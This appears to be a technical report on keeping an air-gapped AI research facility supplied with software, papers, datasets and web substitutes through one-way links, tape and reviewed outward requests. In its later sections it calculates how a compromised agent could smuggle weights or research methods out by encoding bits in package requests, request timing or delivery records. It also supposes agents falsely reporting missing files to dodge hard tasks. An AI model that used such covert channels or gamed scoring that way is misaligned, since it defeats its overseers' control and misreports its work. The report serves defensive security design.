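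National laboratories have needs closer to those of AI research, because their scientists build specialised software for unusual machines and keep changing it. Many use Spack, a package manager for supercomputers that normally downloads source code and compiles it. Spack's *Tutorial setup* shows how to create a source mirror, which stores that code in advance for clusters without internet access. Spack's *Build Caches* covers a second option, a store of already compiled packages that Spack can read from an ordinary folder.

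Source code is easier to inspect and can be compiled for the exact machine, while compiled packages save time. A facility can keep both. The developers of Spheral, a simulation code from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, do this. They create a signing key and add it to Spack's trusted keys before installing compiled packages from their mirror.

In *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, Wilke (2019) asked other users how to keep Spack current on restricted systems where he wanted to use it, including one at Livermore. He expected approval of the first mirror to take a week or a month. After that, he wanted to submit weekly updates containing only the changes, which he thought staff could approve in a few hours. Submitting a complete new mirror each time would have restarted the long approval.

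The replies suggested several ways to do this. One user had kept his mirror in Git, a system that records every change to a set of files, and labelled each state to match a release of his software. Another built everything on a connected machine, then copied over the files Spack had downloaded, which he said he did all the time. Todd Gamblin, Spack's creator, suggested recording which files had already crossed but doubted that sending only the differences was worth the trouble. Wilke's times are seven-year-old expectations, not measurements, but they suggest that review limited the pace more than file size did.

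Updates can be more frequent where the process is automatic. Ober describes a defence laboratory that sends new packages inward every hour through one-way equipment, leaving its developers about an hour behind the public internet. He doesn't name the laboratory, so his account is hard to check. Probably no person there reviews each package, since PyPI alone receives about 450 new files an hour.

### How mirrors fail

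A missing indirect dependency often goes unnoticed until a program tries to load it. Iron Bank's older install command tells the installer to ignore dependencies, so the installation succeeds even if a package is missing. Iron Bank therefore has developers start every tool in a new image and look for errors about missing packages. They add the missing file, rebuild and try again until the errors stop. An unattended agent could lose a whole training run if the missing package is needed only for the scoring at the end. A short test of every stage before the run would catch the problem.

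Files for the wrong platform are easier to spot, because the installer rejects them with a message that the platform isn't supported. Specifying the cluster's operating system and processor when downloading fixes this.

Some installers download more files while they run, which is harder to detect from a list of packages. George Hartzell, a participant in Wilke's discussion, gave the example of Nextflow, a tool for managing scientific computations. It installed a small starter program, which downloaded most of the rest on first use. On a disconnected machine, the installation would appear to work, but the first run would fail. AI libraries can behave similarly. Transformers, for instance, tries to download a model by name unless staff set it to work offline or give it the location of a local copy.

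Building a package with the network off exposes installers that download files during the build, but it doesn't catch programs like Nextflow, which download files when they run. To catch those, staff also have to run the finished program with the network off, preferably on a machine that has never had it installed, because files left over from an earlier run can hide the problem.

Licence checks cause trouble mainly with commercial software. A program that confirms its licence with the vendor's server may refuse to start inside the boundary, or may work only until the licence is due for renewal. Iron Bank provides no support for licence keys and leaves vendors to protect their own products. Some installers also need a connection. The instructions for spack-stack, a collection of weather-modelling software, cover an online installer that asks the user to sign in before choosing what to install.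 Its maintainers warn that this may not work on air-gapped systems, although they hadn't yet encountered such a system. Staff can avoid most of these problems by asking vendors for an offline installer and licence before buying. These problems probably matter less for AI research than missing files, because the main training packages are open source.

A facility may not notice that a security fix is late, because a package with a newly discovered flaw keeps working as before and the flaw is announced outside the boundary. Sonatype estimates that a fix takes days to arrive if a facility has a disciplined weekly routine, and three months if it treats each transfer as an exception. The danger is lower because an outsider can't connect to the vulnerable machine, but an agent, an employee or a malicious file already inside could use the flaw. The SL5 draft counts both insiders and AI models as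 possible threats.

To find such flaws, staff need to bring in current vulnerability lists along with the packages and compare them with the bills of materials for everything inside. This works only if the bills of materials are complete. Sonatype's scan of the components shipped in an open-source flight-control system found no problems, but a third of those components had no identifiable version, so the scanner could not have matched them to a flaw that affects particular versions. Urgent fixes also need a faster route than the regular delivery.

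## Papers, datasets and the web

Staff can copy papers and datasets into a sealed facility in much the same way as software packages. The collections are larger, but most change slowly. The web is harder to supply, because an agent can read a stored page, but the page is of little use if the agent has to fill in a form and handle the response.

### What to hold whole and what to select

AI research draws on a handful of large public collections, with these approximate sizes:

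| Collection | Size | How much to hold | When to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, as PDFs and source files | 10 TB | All | Weekly |
| Scholarly papers from all fields | 270 TB | Chosen fields | On request |
| One month of Common Crawl, raw pages | 93 TB | Chosen sites | Monthly |
| The same month, text only | 6.4 TB | All | Monthly |
| FineWeb, a filtered web corpus | 50 TB | All | At each new version |
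| The Stack v2, public source code | 67 TB | All | At each new version |
| English Wikipedia, compressed text | 0.025 TB | All | Monthly |
| One large open-weight model | 0.7 TB | Chosen models | When a useful one appears |

arXiv is the free archive where AI researchers post most of their papers, often before peer review. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) counts 2,983,243 articles in March 2026. The PDFs and source files came to about 5.6 TB in March 2023 and were growing by around 100 GB a month, which puts the total near 10 TB today. The source files are worth keeping because agents can read equations and tables more reliably from them than from a PDF. Roughly a quarter of the source data consists of leftovers that play no part in producing the paper, and staff could drop those before the transfer.

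The wider literature is much larger. OpenAlex's *Full-text PDFs* describes an archive of about 60 million works, with 250 TB of PDFs and another 20 TB of structured text covering 43 million of the works. A facility that studies AI models has little use for most of this. Staff could bring in papers from neighbouring fields such as statistics and neuroscience, and add other papers individually on request.

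Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies a large sample of the public web. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the month's release holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and that about a third of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. Common Crawl has published a release of similar size for every month from January to October 2026. The average raw page takes up 44 KB compressed, so a year of raw pages would take up about 1.1 petabytes (1,100 TB). A frontier developer could buy that much storage, but it would also have to carry all the data across the boundary and screen it. Keeping all the text but choosing raw pages site by site would leave much less to carry and screen, since 100 million raw pages would take up only 4.4 TB.

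For training, a filtered corpus is more useful than a raw crawl. Hugging Face built *FineWeb*, an English-language corpus, from Common Crawl releases going back to 2013. The company's software removes addresses known for malicious or adult content, extracts each page's main text, discards pages that don't look like English or fail quality tests, and deletes near-duplicates within each crawl. The July 2025 version holds 18.5 trillion tokens, and each month of 2025 that it covers added 420 to 560 GB. The filtering code is public, so a facility could process later months itself.

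Single experiments use only a small part of such a corpus. Hugging Face tested its filters by training models with 1.8 billion weights on 27 billion tokens, which is roughly 75 GB of FineWeb. The newest pages aren't always the best for training. Hugging Face found that models trained on different crawls performed differently, and it recommends three crawls from late 2023 and early 2024 for smaller training runs. A training corpus can probably go months without a refresh, but a library of papers needs updating more often than that.

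Datasets also change after release. Hugging Face reprocessed 11 of FineWeb's crawls after finding a bug in the removal of duplicates. It later restored about 400 billion tokens missing from nine other crawls, and it removed content from some sites after a legal demand. Staff should therefore record which version each experiment used and bring in corrections and removals as they appear. The facility would also need Common Crawl's published list of sites whose owners have sent it legal opt-out requests.

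FineWeb contains little code, so Hugging Face suggests combining it with The Stack v2, a collection of public source code that the BigCode project released in 2024. The standard version of The Stack v2 contains identifiers for the files but not the code itself, which is stored in a separate archive, Software Heritage. Staff would need to download the code as well before carrying the dataset across the gap.

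Hugging Face also suggests adding Wikipedia, whose English text is a little larger than an AI container image. The size of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights at about one byte each, or 0.7 TB, so a hundred models of that size would need 70 TB. Public sites host far too many models to copy them all, but many are slight variations on others, and a released set of weights doesn't change.

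The collections worth keeping in full, excluding models, total about 134 TB. That is three times the size of PyPI, and most of it has to cross the air gap only once.

### A week of new papers

The literature needs the most frequent updates, though each update is small. arXiv's artificial intelligence list, *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026), has 4,580 entries, or about 1,030 a week. Dividing arXiv's estimated size in March 2026 by its number of articles gives an average of 3 MB each. Recent papers tend to have more figures, so 5 MB is a safer allowance for a PDF and its source. At that size, a week of new AI papers takes up about 5 GB.

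That count probably misses some relevant work, because arXiv has separate categories for machine learning, language and computer vision. Counting all of computer science avoids this. *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025) lists 15,237 computer science entries for that month, or about 3,440 a week. A week's papers would total 17 GB, less than a sixth of the estimated weekly update for PyPI. The text alone, at perhaps 100 KB a paper, would be about a third of a gigabyte.

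arXiv updates its bulk archive only about once a month, so a facility that relied on it could be missing papers from the past few weeks. For new papers, the *Bulk Access Overview* recommends arXiv's export service, a separate site that programs may crawl.

The maximum age of the newest paper in the internal library depends on the delivery schedule. arXiv publishes new papers from Sunday to Thursday, according to *Availability of submissions*. Suppose staff collect the week's papers every Friday and the files reach the library on Saturday. The newest papers are then two days old on arrival and nine days old just before the next delivery. With weekly deliveries, the maximum age is seven days plus the time between publication and delivery, so if screening took a week instead of a day, the newest paper could be 15 days old.

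Those figures overstate the disadvantage, because researchers outside have no new papers on Friday or Saturday either. In the first schedule, a paper waits at most six days, from Sunday's publication to Saturday's delivery. Moderation at arXiv can delay a paper longer, but it affects everyone equally.

A week's delay in receiving papers would rarely spoil an experiment, but it matters more when a rival publishes a result that makes a planned training run pointless. To catch such cases, staff could send in a short daily list of titles and abstracts, and the full papers could follow on the normal schedule. The same updates should include arXiv's replacements and withdrawal notices, or agents may keep building on retracted results.

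### Searching a dated copy

A library of three million papers is useful only if agents can search it. They can't send queries to a search company without a network connection, so a local program has to search the stored copy, using an index that staff have built in advance.

The simplest index is a list of addresses. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes one with a row for every page in a crawl, giving the site, language, file type, whether the download succeeded, and a pointer to the stored page. An agent could use it to find every saved page from the PyTorch documentation site, but not to find pages that explain why a certain piece of attention code corrupts training, because the index doesn't record what the pages are about. The pointers lead to the raw pages, so a facility that holds only the text version needs a separate index.

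A keyword index lists the documents that contain each word. When an agent searches for "Gemma attention bug", the program looks up the lists for those three words and ranks documents higher when they contain rare words such as "Gemma" several times. This is fast, but it can miss a bug report that describes the same fault in other words.

*Vector search* addresses that weakness. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program converts the agent's question the same way and returns the passages with the closest vectors. An index of every arXiv paper, with 30 passages per paper and 1,024 two-byte numbers per vector, would take up under 200 GB. One vector for every page of the August crawl would need 4.4 TB.

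The quality of the search program makes a large difference. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of hard research questions, gives agents a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a good vector search. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may compensate better for poor search results. Still, if agents in a sealed facility struggle, its staff should check the search program before blaming the lack of internet access. Commercial search engines also learn from the clicks of enormous numbers of users, which a local program can't do.

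Every search result should show the date of the copy it came from. An agent that finds no earlier work on its idea needs that date, because somebody may have published the idea last week. Common Crawl ran its August crawl from the 7th to the 20th and released it on the 24th. If the next crawl arrived a month later, the pages in the old copy would by then be 35 to 48 days old. If the agent records that its search covered papers up to, say, 9 October, a later check can cover the rest.

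Local search also has an advantage over the web, because a query to a local index never leaves the building.

### Pages that respond

AI developers want their models to use websites as well as read them, for instance to book a trip or update a customer record. Training for this requires pages that respond to the agent's actions. There are three main substitutes for live sites.

A *recorded snapshot* stores a site's replies to a set of requests. When the agent makes one of those requests, a local server returns the stored reply. This works well for an encyclopedia or a manual, where each address leads to one fixed page. The benchmark by Cole and colleagues already limits agents to a dated snapshot of the web. A snapshot fails when the agent makes a request that nobody recorded. An online shop with 1,000 products has more than 166 million possible baskets of three different items, so a recording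 can cover only a tiny fraction of what customers might do.

Recordings also have gaps. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and a general crawler doesn't capture pages behind a login. Paris and colleagues note that Common Crawl cuts off files at 5 MiB, up from 1 MiB before March 2025. Many long PDFs are larger than that, so staff should get papers and manuals from their publishers rather than from a crawl.

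A *simulated site* runs real website software on a local machine, with invented customers and products. The software calculates a reply to each action, so the agent can do things nobody has recorded, such as putting any three items in its basket. *WebArena* (2023) gives agents working copies of several kinds of site, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. The sites can return to their starting state after each attempt, so thousands of agents can practise on identical copies. Agents practising on a live shop would annoy the owner and might place real orders.

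Simulated websites lack variety. The August crawl covers 40 million hosts, while an engineering team might build a few hundred convincing simulations. Agents trained only on those could learn habits that fail elsewhere, such as expecting the search box to be at the top of the page. Real sites also change their layout without notice, show unexpected pop-up windows and contain text meant to mislead the reader. A team can add such features to a simulation, but only the ones it thinks of.

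The third substitute is a language model that makes up the search results. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained agents to search by having a model answer their queries with documents it wrote itself, some useful and some deliberately unhelpful. When the model writing the documents had 7 billion weights, the agents did about as well as agents trained with a real search engine, and when it had 14 billion, they did better.

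This is direct evidence that a simulation can replace the live web in one kind of training, but the conditions were favourable. The agents were answering factual questions, and the researchers gave the simulator the correct answer to each question so that it could write relevant documents. A sealed facility could do the same in training, where it knows the answers, but not in research on an open question, because the simulator would have to make up the facts. The experiment also covered only search. A model simulating an online shop would have to keep track of prices, stock and baskets over dozens of steps.

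Developers could test how much worse their simulated sites are than live ones for training, without exposing frontier weights. Outside the air gap, they could train one copy of a public model on simulated sites and another on live ones, then compare the two on live sites that neither has seen. Similar results would give them some reason to trust the simulations inside the air gap. A frontier model might behave differently from a smaller public one, though, and its performance on the live web would stay unknown until the developer released it or ran it somewhere less isolated.

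### Tasks with missing files

A task can depend on an internet connection even when it has nothing to do with browsing, as the spreadsheet task with the Google Drive links did. OpenAI reports that the agent, which had no internet access, kept looking for a solution for an extended period, which wasted compute and rewarded nothing the company wanted the model to learn.

A live connection might not have helped. The missing protein database file also held up a second agent, which could reach web content through OpenAI's cached service. That agent searched for the file by name, by digest (a hash of its contents) and by the protein sequence, and didn't find it. The task's authors presumably had the file on their own machines and never included it with the task.

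In both cases the task contained a reference to a file instead of the file itself. An agent in a sealed network can follow a reference only if the file is also inside the network. Every task should therefore enter with all the files it needs. For packages, a resolver already finds the dependencies before the transfer, and tasks need an equivalent step.

A program outside the boundary would search the task's instructions, code and data for web addresses and the names of files, datasets and models. It would download each item, record its hash and point the reference to the local copy. Some downloaded documents will contain links of their own. Following every link would eventually download much of the web, so staff need a stopping rule, such as fetching only what the instructions tell the agent to use.

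Searching for references won't catch everything. The protein task may have contained only the name of a file, with no link. A more reliable check is to solve each task with the network switched off before it enters the air-gapped environment, using a reference solution if one exists or an ordinary public model if not. Staff should repair or discard any task that fails because of a missing file. Training runs use too many tasks for staff to do this by hand. If a collection held 100,000 tasks and only 1% were missing a file, agents would face 1,000 impossible tasks.

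Some faulty tasks will still get through, so agents need an acceptable way to stop. A training environment could let them report that a named file is missing, and score that report above a made-up answer or an attempt to bypass the network limits. The scoring would have to check that the file is actually missing, or agents could learn to avoid hard tasks by claiming that one is. Staff could also use the reports to find which tasks to repair.

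Packaging files with a task is also useful outside sealed networks, because links break and online documents change. A task that includes its own files will still be the same test a year later.

### Licensed, annotated and customer data

Developers also use private data that changes over time. Some of it can be copied into the air-gapped environment, but some is created only in response to information sent out of that environment.

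Licensed collections, such as a publisher's books or a news archive, are the simplest to bring in, because the publisher delivers the files and staff import them like any other dataset. Most of the difficulties are in the contract. A publisher may offer only a search service on its own servers, which a sealed network can't use, so the developer has to negotiate for a full copy. The licence may require deletion when it ends, or regular reports on how the material is used. These reports carry information out of the sealed network, so the developer would want to agree on their content before signing.

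Annotations are labels or judgments that people, often contractors working from home, add to data. Whether these people can work outside the boundary depends on what they need to see. Contractors who write 5,000 reference answers to maths questions need nothing from inside, and their work can cross as ordinary files. But if they are comparing two answers from an unreleased model, each batch has to be transferred out. Those answers reveal what the model can do, and a rival who obtained enough of them could train its own model to imitate the unreleased one.

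The developer could bring those contractors on site, which is slow and limits how many it can hire. It could have them judge an older, public model instead and accept that the newer one makes different mistakes. Or it could use an AI grader inside the boundary and check its grades against a small number of staff judgments. The third option is probably the most practical for routine work, since most methods in the study by Chen and colleagues already trained on text that the model had written. AI grading is weakest where nobody inside has the expertise to check it, such as specialised areas of medicine or law.

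Usage logs record what customers ask a released product and how they react to its answers. The logs come from machines outside the sealed network and only need to travel inward. A million conversations a day at 10 KB each would be 10 GB a day, which is easily manageable. Before the transfer, staff would have to remove personal details and anything that customers haven't agreed to share. They would also have to allow for customers who write text to influence later training.

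Logs only cover the product customers already have, but researchers often want to know how people would react to a change. Developers normally find out by giving a new version to a small share of users and comparing the results. That version would have to run outside the sealed network, on machines that customers can reach. Researchers inside the network could replay old conversations through the new model and have a grader score its answers. But customers would have replied differently to different answers, so the replay becomes less realistic with every turn.

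## Moving data across the gap in one direction

Packages, papers and datasets have to enter the sealed research network without giving weights or research results a way out. Governments have the same problem when they bring public material into classified networks, and they handle it with a security rule from the 1970s and hardware that physically enforces it.

### Read down, write up

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid the mathematical groundwork for the rule at MITRE, an American research organisation. The model that now carries their names gives every program and every file a security level. If L stands for level, the model has two main conditions:

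- A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file).
- A program may write to a file only if L(file) ≥ L(program).

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, restated the model in modern notation and ranks it among the most influential early models of computer security.

A secret program may therefore read a public document but may not write to one. The first condition keeps people without clearance from reading secret files. The second addresses a less obvious danger, that a cleared person may run a program in good faith and it covertly copies whatever it reads. Such a program can still read secrets, but it cannot write them anywhere public.

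In a facility that holds frontier weights, the agents and their experiments are at the high level and PyPI is at the low level. The agents may read PyPI's packages but may not send PyPI anything. On an ordinary network they can't read a package without sending something, because a computer has to request a remote file, and the request is a write. With inbound transfer, a computer outside sends copies inward without waiting for a request, and the agents read the copies. The security model allows this because a low-level program may write upward.

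The model protects only secrecy. A harmful package that travels inward breaks neither condition, so staff have to screen for it separately.

### A transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a transceiver at each end that both sends and detects light. *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024), a security certification document, describes a commercial one-way link. The manufacturer modified the transceivers so that one end can only transmit and the other can only receive. An attacker who takes over the inside computer can't send anything back over the link, because that end has no working transmitter.

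Software on the outside computer accepts a file over a normal network connection, strips off the network addresses and sends the contents through the fibre. Software on the inside computer checks the contents and opens a new connection to pass them to a server there. In the document's typical case, an industrial plant points the link outward so it can report readings without letting anyone send commands in. A sealed research network would point the link inward.

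The certification assumes that staff with physical access to the equipment won't try to get around it, that the equipment is in a controlled room, and that no other channel joins the two networks. The SL5 draft treats insiders as possible attackers, so a developer following it couldn't rely on the first assumption. The developer could require two people to be present whenever anyone opens the equipment cabinet.

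Some equipment with a similar name offers much weaker protection. *Cross-Domain Solutions*, a guide from Waterfall Security, which sells one-way equipment, warns that some "data diodes" are ordinary computers running software, which an attacker could subvert. A "unidirectional firewall" usually controls only which side may open a connection, and data then flows both ways. Some organisations try to make their own diode by cutting wires in a network cable, but most network hardware then switches to sending and receiving over the remaining wires. A technician may also later replace the odd-looking cable with a normal one.

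The maker of the optical diode also sells a "unidirectional security gateway" that lets a little information back. Fernández Otero (2025) explains in *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Unidirectional Security Gateway* that the receiving computer records whether each delivery succeeded, and the sending computer can read the record. When the link points into a sealed network, that record can carry information out. If harmful software inside could choose the result of 1,000 deliveries a second, at one bit each, it could send out about 11 MB a day. Stealing a terabyte of model weights this way would take about 250 years, but 11 MB is enough for many research notes. A sealed facility would do better to give up the delivery record and use the optical diode.

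### Sending without an acknowledgement

On a normal connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats whatever is missing. A one-way link carries no confirmations, so most internet software can't run over it unchanged. The usual command for installing a Python package, for instance, would wait for a reply that can't arrive. Waterfall Security describes gateway software that copies whole servers. It queries an outside database for recent changes, perhaps every second, sends them through the link and applies them to a copy inside the air-gapped network. Agents then use the copy as they would the original.

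The sender can make up for lost data by sending everything more than once. If the weekly PyPI update of 110 GB is split into 110,000 blocks of 1 MB, and the link randomly loses one block in 100,000, then about two updates in three will arrive incomplete when each block is sent once. Sending each block twice doubles the amount of data transmitted, but an update then fails only when both copies of the same block are lost, which would happen about once in 90,000 updates.

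An error-correcting code gives nearly as much protection with far less extra data. In a simple version, the sender follows every ten blocks with an eleventh computed from them. Each bit of the eleventh block records whether the matching bits in the other ten contain an odd or even number of ones. If one block goes missing, the receiver can reconstruct it from the rest. An update now fails only if two blocks from the same group of eleven disappear, which would happen about once in 16,500 updates. The code adds only 10% to the data. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises forward error correction, the general name for such codes, as a feature of the company's one-way device.

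Real losses often come in bursts, for example when the inside computer can't keep up with the incoming data, and a burst can destroy several blocks in the same group. Sending a second copy a few hours later protects against such bursts.

The inside computer then checks each file against the hash in the manifest. If staff number the deliveries, it can also detect a missing delivery. But it can't report either problem to the sender. Livermore Computing, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, runs a one-way link into its classified machines and tells users not to expect a notice when a file arrives. Users call a hotline if the file hasn't appeared after 15 minutes. In a sealed facility, a call about a particular file would carry information outward, so it would be better to repeat every delivery on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything went wrong.

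### Cross-domain solutions

A one-way link controls which way data moves but doesn't check what the data contains. American agencies therefore combine links with filters in a *cross-domain solution*, an approved system for moving data between networks of different sensitivity. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), contrasts this with a firewall, which normally connects networks at the same security level. A cross-domain solution lets only a few services through, such as email or file transfer, and filters their contents closely.

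Some cross-domain solutions move no files. Adam describes an "access" type that shows a less secret computer's screen to someone at a more secret desk. The screen image travels in, and the person's keystrokes and mouse movements travel out. A researcher in a sealed facility could browse the web this way at modest risk. It would suit agents poorly, because an agent can type continuously and very fast, and everything it typed would leave the facility.

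The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the government's requirements under a strategy called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect classified US government information or are for export. NSA keeps its standards library on government networks, so outsiders learn the requirements mostly through briefings and vendors. Adam reports that NSA updates them every year to deal with new threats. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* presents one-way hardware as essential when either side of a transfer is a less trusted network, such as the internet. Owl sells that hardware, but the situation it describes would include a network that holds frontier weights and takes in public data.

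A private AI developer doesn't have to follow Raise the Bar unless it handles classified information, but it could still save years by buying a product the NSA has already approved. Adam estimates that a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars, and says a suitable one most likely exists already. A developer that started its own design now could easily miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

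Cross-domain solutions need continuing work after purchase. US Department of Defense policy (DoD, 2015) requires a designated official to decide whether the risk of each one is acceptable, and requires outdated ones to be replaced. Adam says they also need regular patching, constant monitoring and a new accreditation every year. He warns that they are valuable targets, since an attacker who controls one controls the crossing point.

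The closest published parallel to supplying an AI research network comes from software development. Mohseni (2025) reports in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that the Defense Information Systems Agency received approval to link its unclassified and classified development environments through a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services. This is faster than burning files onto CDs and carrying them across, but the agency published no transfer times, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

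### Disks, tapes and the people who carry them

Staff at a facility with no network link have to carry data in by hand, which engineers call "sneakernet". Bachicha, who leads cross-domain transfer work at Sandia National Laboratories, counts it as a transfer method alongside data diodes. Its weakness is that someone can copy model weights onto the same disk that brought packages in and carry them out.

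American rules for classified networks therefore concentrate on writing to removable media. Administrators of machines on SIPRNet, the network for secret material, must turn it off by default and allow it only for people the responsible official has approved, according to STIG Viewer (2025), a website that republishes military security settings. DSS's *CTO 10 133 Guidance Checklist* has contractors log everything they take off the network, including the time, the document's subject, type and size, and the person who requested it.

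The approved people are designated transfer officers. The *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020) from DCSA, the agency that oversees American defence contractors, requires a manager to request the appointment. The employee must train for the role and accept responsibility in writing, and a security officer must certify that the employee knows the classification rules. The form also limits outward transfers to plain text, web pages and three image formats. A similar limit in an AI facility would let an officer take out a short report but not openly take out a file of weights. Someone could still disguise data as text or hide it in an image.

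A stricter precaution is to use each disk only once. Staff fill it outside, read it inside and then store or destroy it there, so no disk leaves the facility. For small deliveries, they could use write-once optical discs and fit the machines inside with read-only drives. A weekly PyPI update would fit on one or two of the largest Blu-ray discs. Single use becomes expensive for larger deliveries. A petabyte delivered on 20 TB disks would leave 50 disks to store or destroy.

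Livermore offers users both a one-way link and tape, which makes it a useful comparison. Livermore Computing gives these details:

| | One-way link | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time to arrive | 10 to 15 minutes | Within 4 hours |
| Capacity | 1 TB | 3 TB |
| Work for operators | None for a normal transfer | Write the tape and carry it across |
| Notice of arrival | None | Email to the sender |
| Direction | Inward only | Inward and outward |

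Livermore now recommends tape only for very large one-off deliveries and for outward transfers. An earlier Livermore notice limited files on the link to 10 GB each and discouraged routine use of tape, which was moved only during working hours.

Outward transfers are much harder to arrange. Any user can get permission to send files in, and that permission doesn't expire. Permission to send files out requires approval from a division or department head and must be renewed every year. Livermore Computing allows only text files through its standard outward process, and two trained reviewers have to agree that each file is unclassified. If they reject a file, the system deletes it and overwrites the space it occupied. Images and films go through a separate process.

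The inward service replaces hyphens and spaces in file names with underscores, and it can't accept folders. Python package files normally have hyphens in their names, so an install command inside would look for names that no longer exist. The hashes would still match because the contents haven't changed, so staff might take a while to find the fault. Livermore's solution is to pack the files into a single archive before the transfer and unpack them on the other side.

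For routine deliveries, the link is probably safer and faster than sending disks by courier, since an attacker could bribe the courier or tamper with a disk on the way. The link's main risks come from its installation and from nearby equipment. Waterfall Security warns that infected machines on opposite sides of a boundary can exchange signals through sound or slight changes in temperature if they are close together. It recommends keeping them in different buildings where possible, which a long fibre makes easy. However, a facility that adopts the strict definition of an air gap can't use the link and would have to accept the extra labour of moving disks by hand.

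### How long the deliveries take

Fernández Otero's 2024 document lists transmitters rated at 1, 10 and 25 Gbit/s. Waterfall Security and BAE Systems also advertise 10 Gbit/s. Some of the rated capacity goes to error correction and gaps between files. If 70% is usable, a 10 Gbit/s link (1.25 GB a second) would deliver 0.875 GB a second, or about 76 TB a day. A petabyte would take about 13 days.

Applying this to the collections from earlier sections gives the following times:

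| Delivery | Size | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week of computer science papers | 17 GB | 3 minutes | 19 seconds | 8 seconds |
| A week of PyPI updates | 110 GB | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 50 seconds |
| One large open-weight model | 0.7 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A month of Common Crawl text | 6.4 TB | 20 hours | 2 hours | 49 minutes |
| All of PyPI | 43.6 TB | 5.8 days | 14 hours | 5.5 hours |
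| Papers, code and text kept whole | 134 TB | 18 days | 1.8 days | 17 hours |
| A year of raw Common Crawl pages | 1.1 PB | 146 days | 15 days | 5.8 days |

The first transfer into a new facility might include all of PyPI, a hundred large open models, and the 134 TB of papers, code and text. That is about 248 TB, which would take a little over three days on a 10 Gbit/s link. Copying npm too would add at least eight hours.

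Regular supplies need far less. A typical weekly delivery might consist of the PyPI update, the computer science papers, 70 GB of customer logs and a quarter of the month's web text. Together these come to about 1.8 TB, which the same link could deliver in 34 minutes. Staff could send everything three times and still finish within two hours. Screening time is likely to limit deliveries long before the link's speed does.

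Disks can be faster than a link for very large deliveries because staff can fill many at once. Fifty 20 TB disks that each copy 250 MB a second take 22 hours to fill in parallel and another 22 to read inside the facility, so a petabyte could arrive in about two days plus the journey. A 10 Gbit/s link would need nearly two weeks. For the weekly PyPI update, copying takes only seven minutes, and the courier and the checks at the door cause most of the delay. The cheapest plan for many facilities may be to carry in the first petabyte on disks and use a link from then on.

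### What a request gives away

Even a large mirror will sometimes lack something an agent needs, so the facility needs a way to send requests out. A second one-way link, pointing outward, could carry them. But the two links together make a two-way connection, which an attacker could use to send instructions in and receive answers, so the outward link needs much tighter limits than the inward one.

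Those limits depend on how much information a request can carry. Suppose agents may ask only for packages by name, and PyPI offers about 700,000. Choosing one conveys at most log₂(700,000), or about 19.4 bits. A compromised agent could encode data in its choices, with each package name standing for a pattern of bits, and an attacker who saw the list of requests could decode it.

With 1,000 requests a day, the list carries about 19,400 bits (2.4 kB) daily. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than a million years to leave. Limits on how fast data may leave the weight enclave are based on the same kind of calculation.

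Research ideas are much smaller than weights. RAND notes that a few lines of code can convey some of the techniques that improve AI systems. In plain text, 2.4 kB is about 400 English words. A 300-byte description of a training method would need 124 requests, an eighth of the daily total. A limit that protects weights very well can therefore give almost no protection to the methods used to produce them.

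Honest requests leak information too, since a dozen papers on one obscure kind of attention would suggest what the lab is working on.

Sending requests on a fixed schedule removes the information in their timing. If requests leave as soon as agents make them and an observer can time each one to the second, 1,000 requests could carry up to 3.4 kB a day. Holding them for a single daily list brings this back to 2.4 kB. If staff also sort the list alphabetically, agents can't encode information in the order, and the maximum falls to 1.4 kB. A sorted weekly list of 7,000 names would carry about 1 kB for each day it covers. Batching also hides which experiment each package is for, but it makes agents wait longer. Even 1 kB is more than enough for the 300-byte description.

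Human review is better at enforcing a format than at finding hidden messages. Waterfall Security gives the example of a military command centre that orders shipments from civilian companies. The centre's software writes each order as a small text file with a fixed layout. A filter checks the layout, and then a person checks the order for anything revealing before a one-way link sends it out. An AI facility could handle requests the same way and refuse free text, since a "reason for request" box could contain secret information. A web address is nearly as bad, because it can contain almost any text.

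However, a reviewer who sees a list of ordinary packages can't tell whether an agent chose them to spell out a message. Review restricts such messages mainly by limiting the number of requests. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 requests would take a person more than eight hours to review. If staff approved only 20 a week, each week's list could carry at most 49 bytes, and the 300-byte description would take over six weeks to send.

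Such a low limit is bearable if staff copy more than anyone needs, because agents then rarely have to make requests. Staff can also make the requests less precise. They could divide PyPI into 700 groups of 1,000 packages and let agents request only whole groups. Each request would then carry about 9.5 bits instead of 19.4. An average group would take up about 62 GB, so 20 groups a week would add about 1.25 TB, which would take 24 minutes to transfer over the 10 Gbit/s link.

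| Arrangement | Most it can carry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests a day, sent at once | 3.4 kB a day | Little |
| 1,000 a day in one list, unsorted | 2.4 kB a day | A wait of up to a day |
| 1,000 a day in one list, sorted | 1.4 kB a day | A wait of up to a day |
| 20 reviewed requests a week | 49 bytes a week | Agents go without some items |
| 20 reviewed requests a week for whole groups | 24 bytes a week | 1.25 TB more data a week to bring in and screen |

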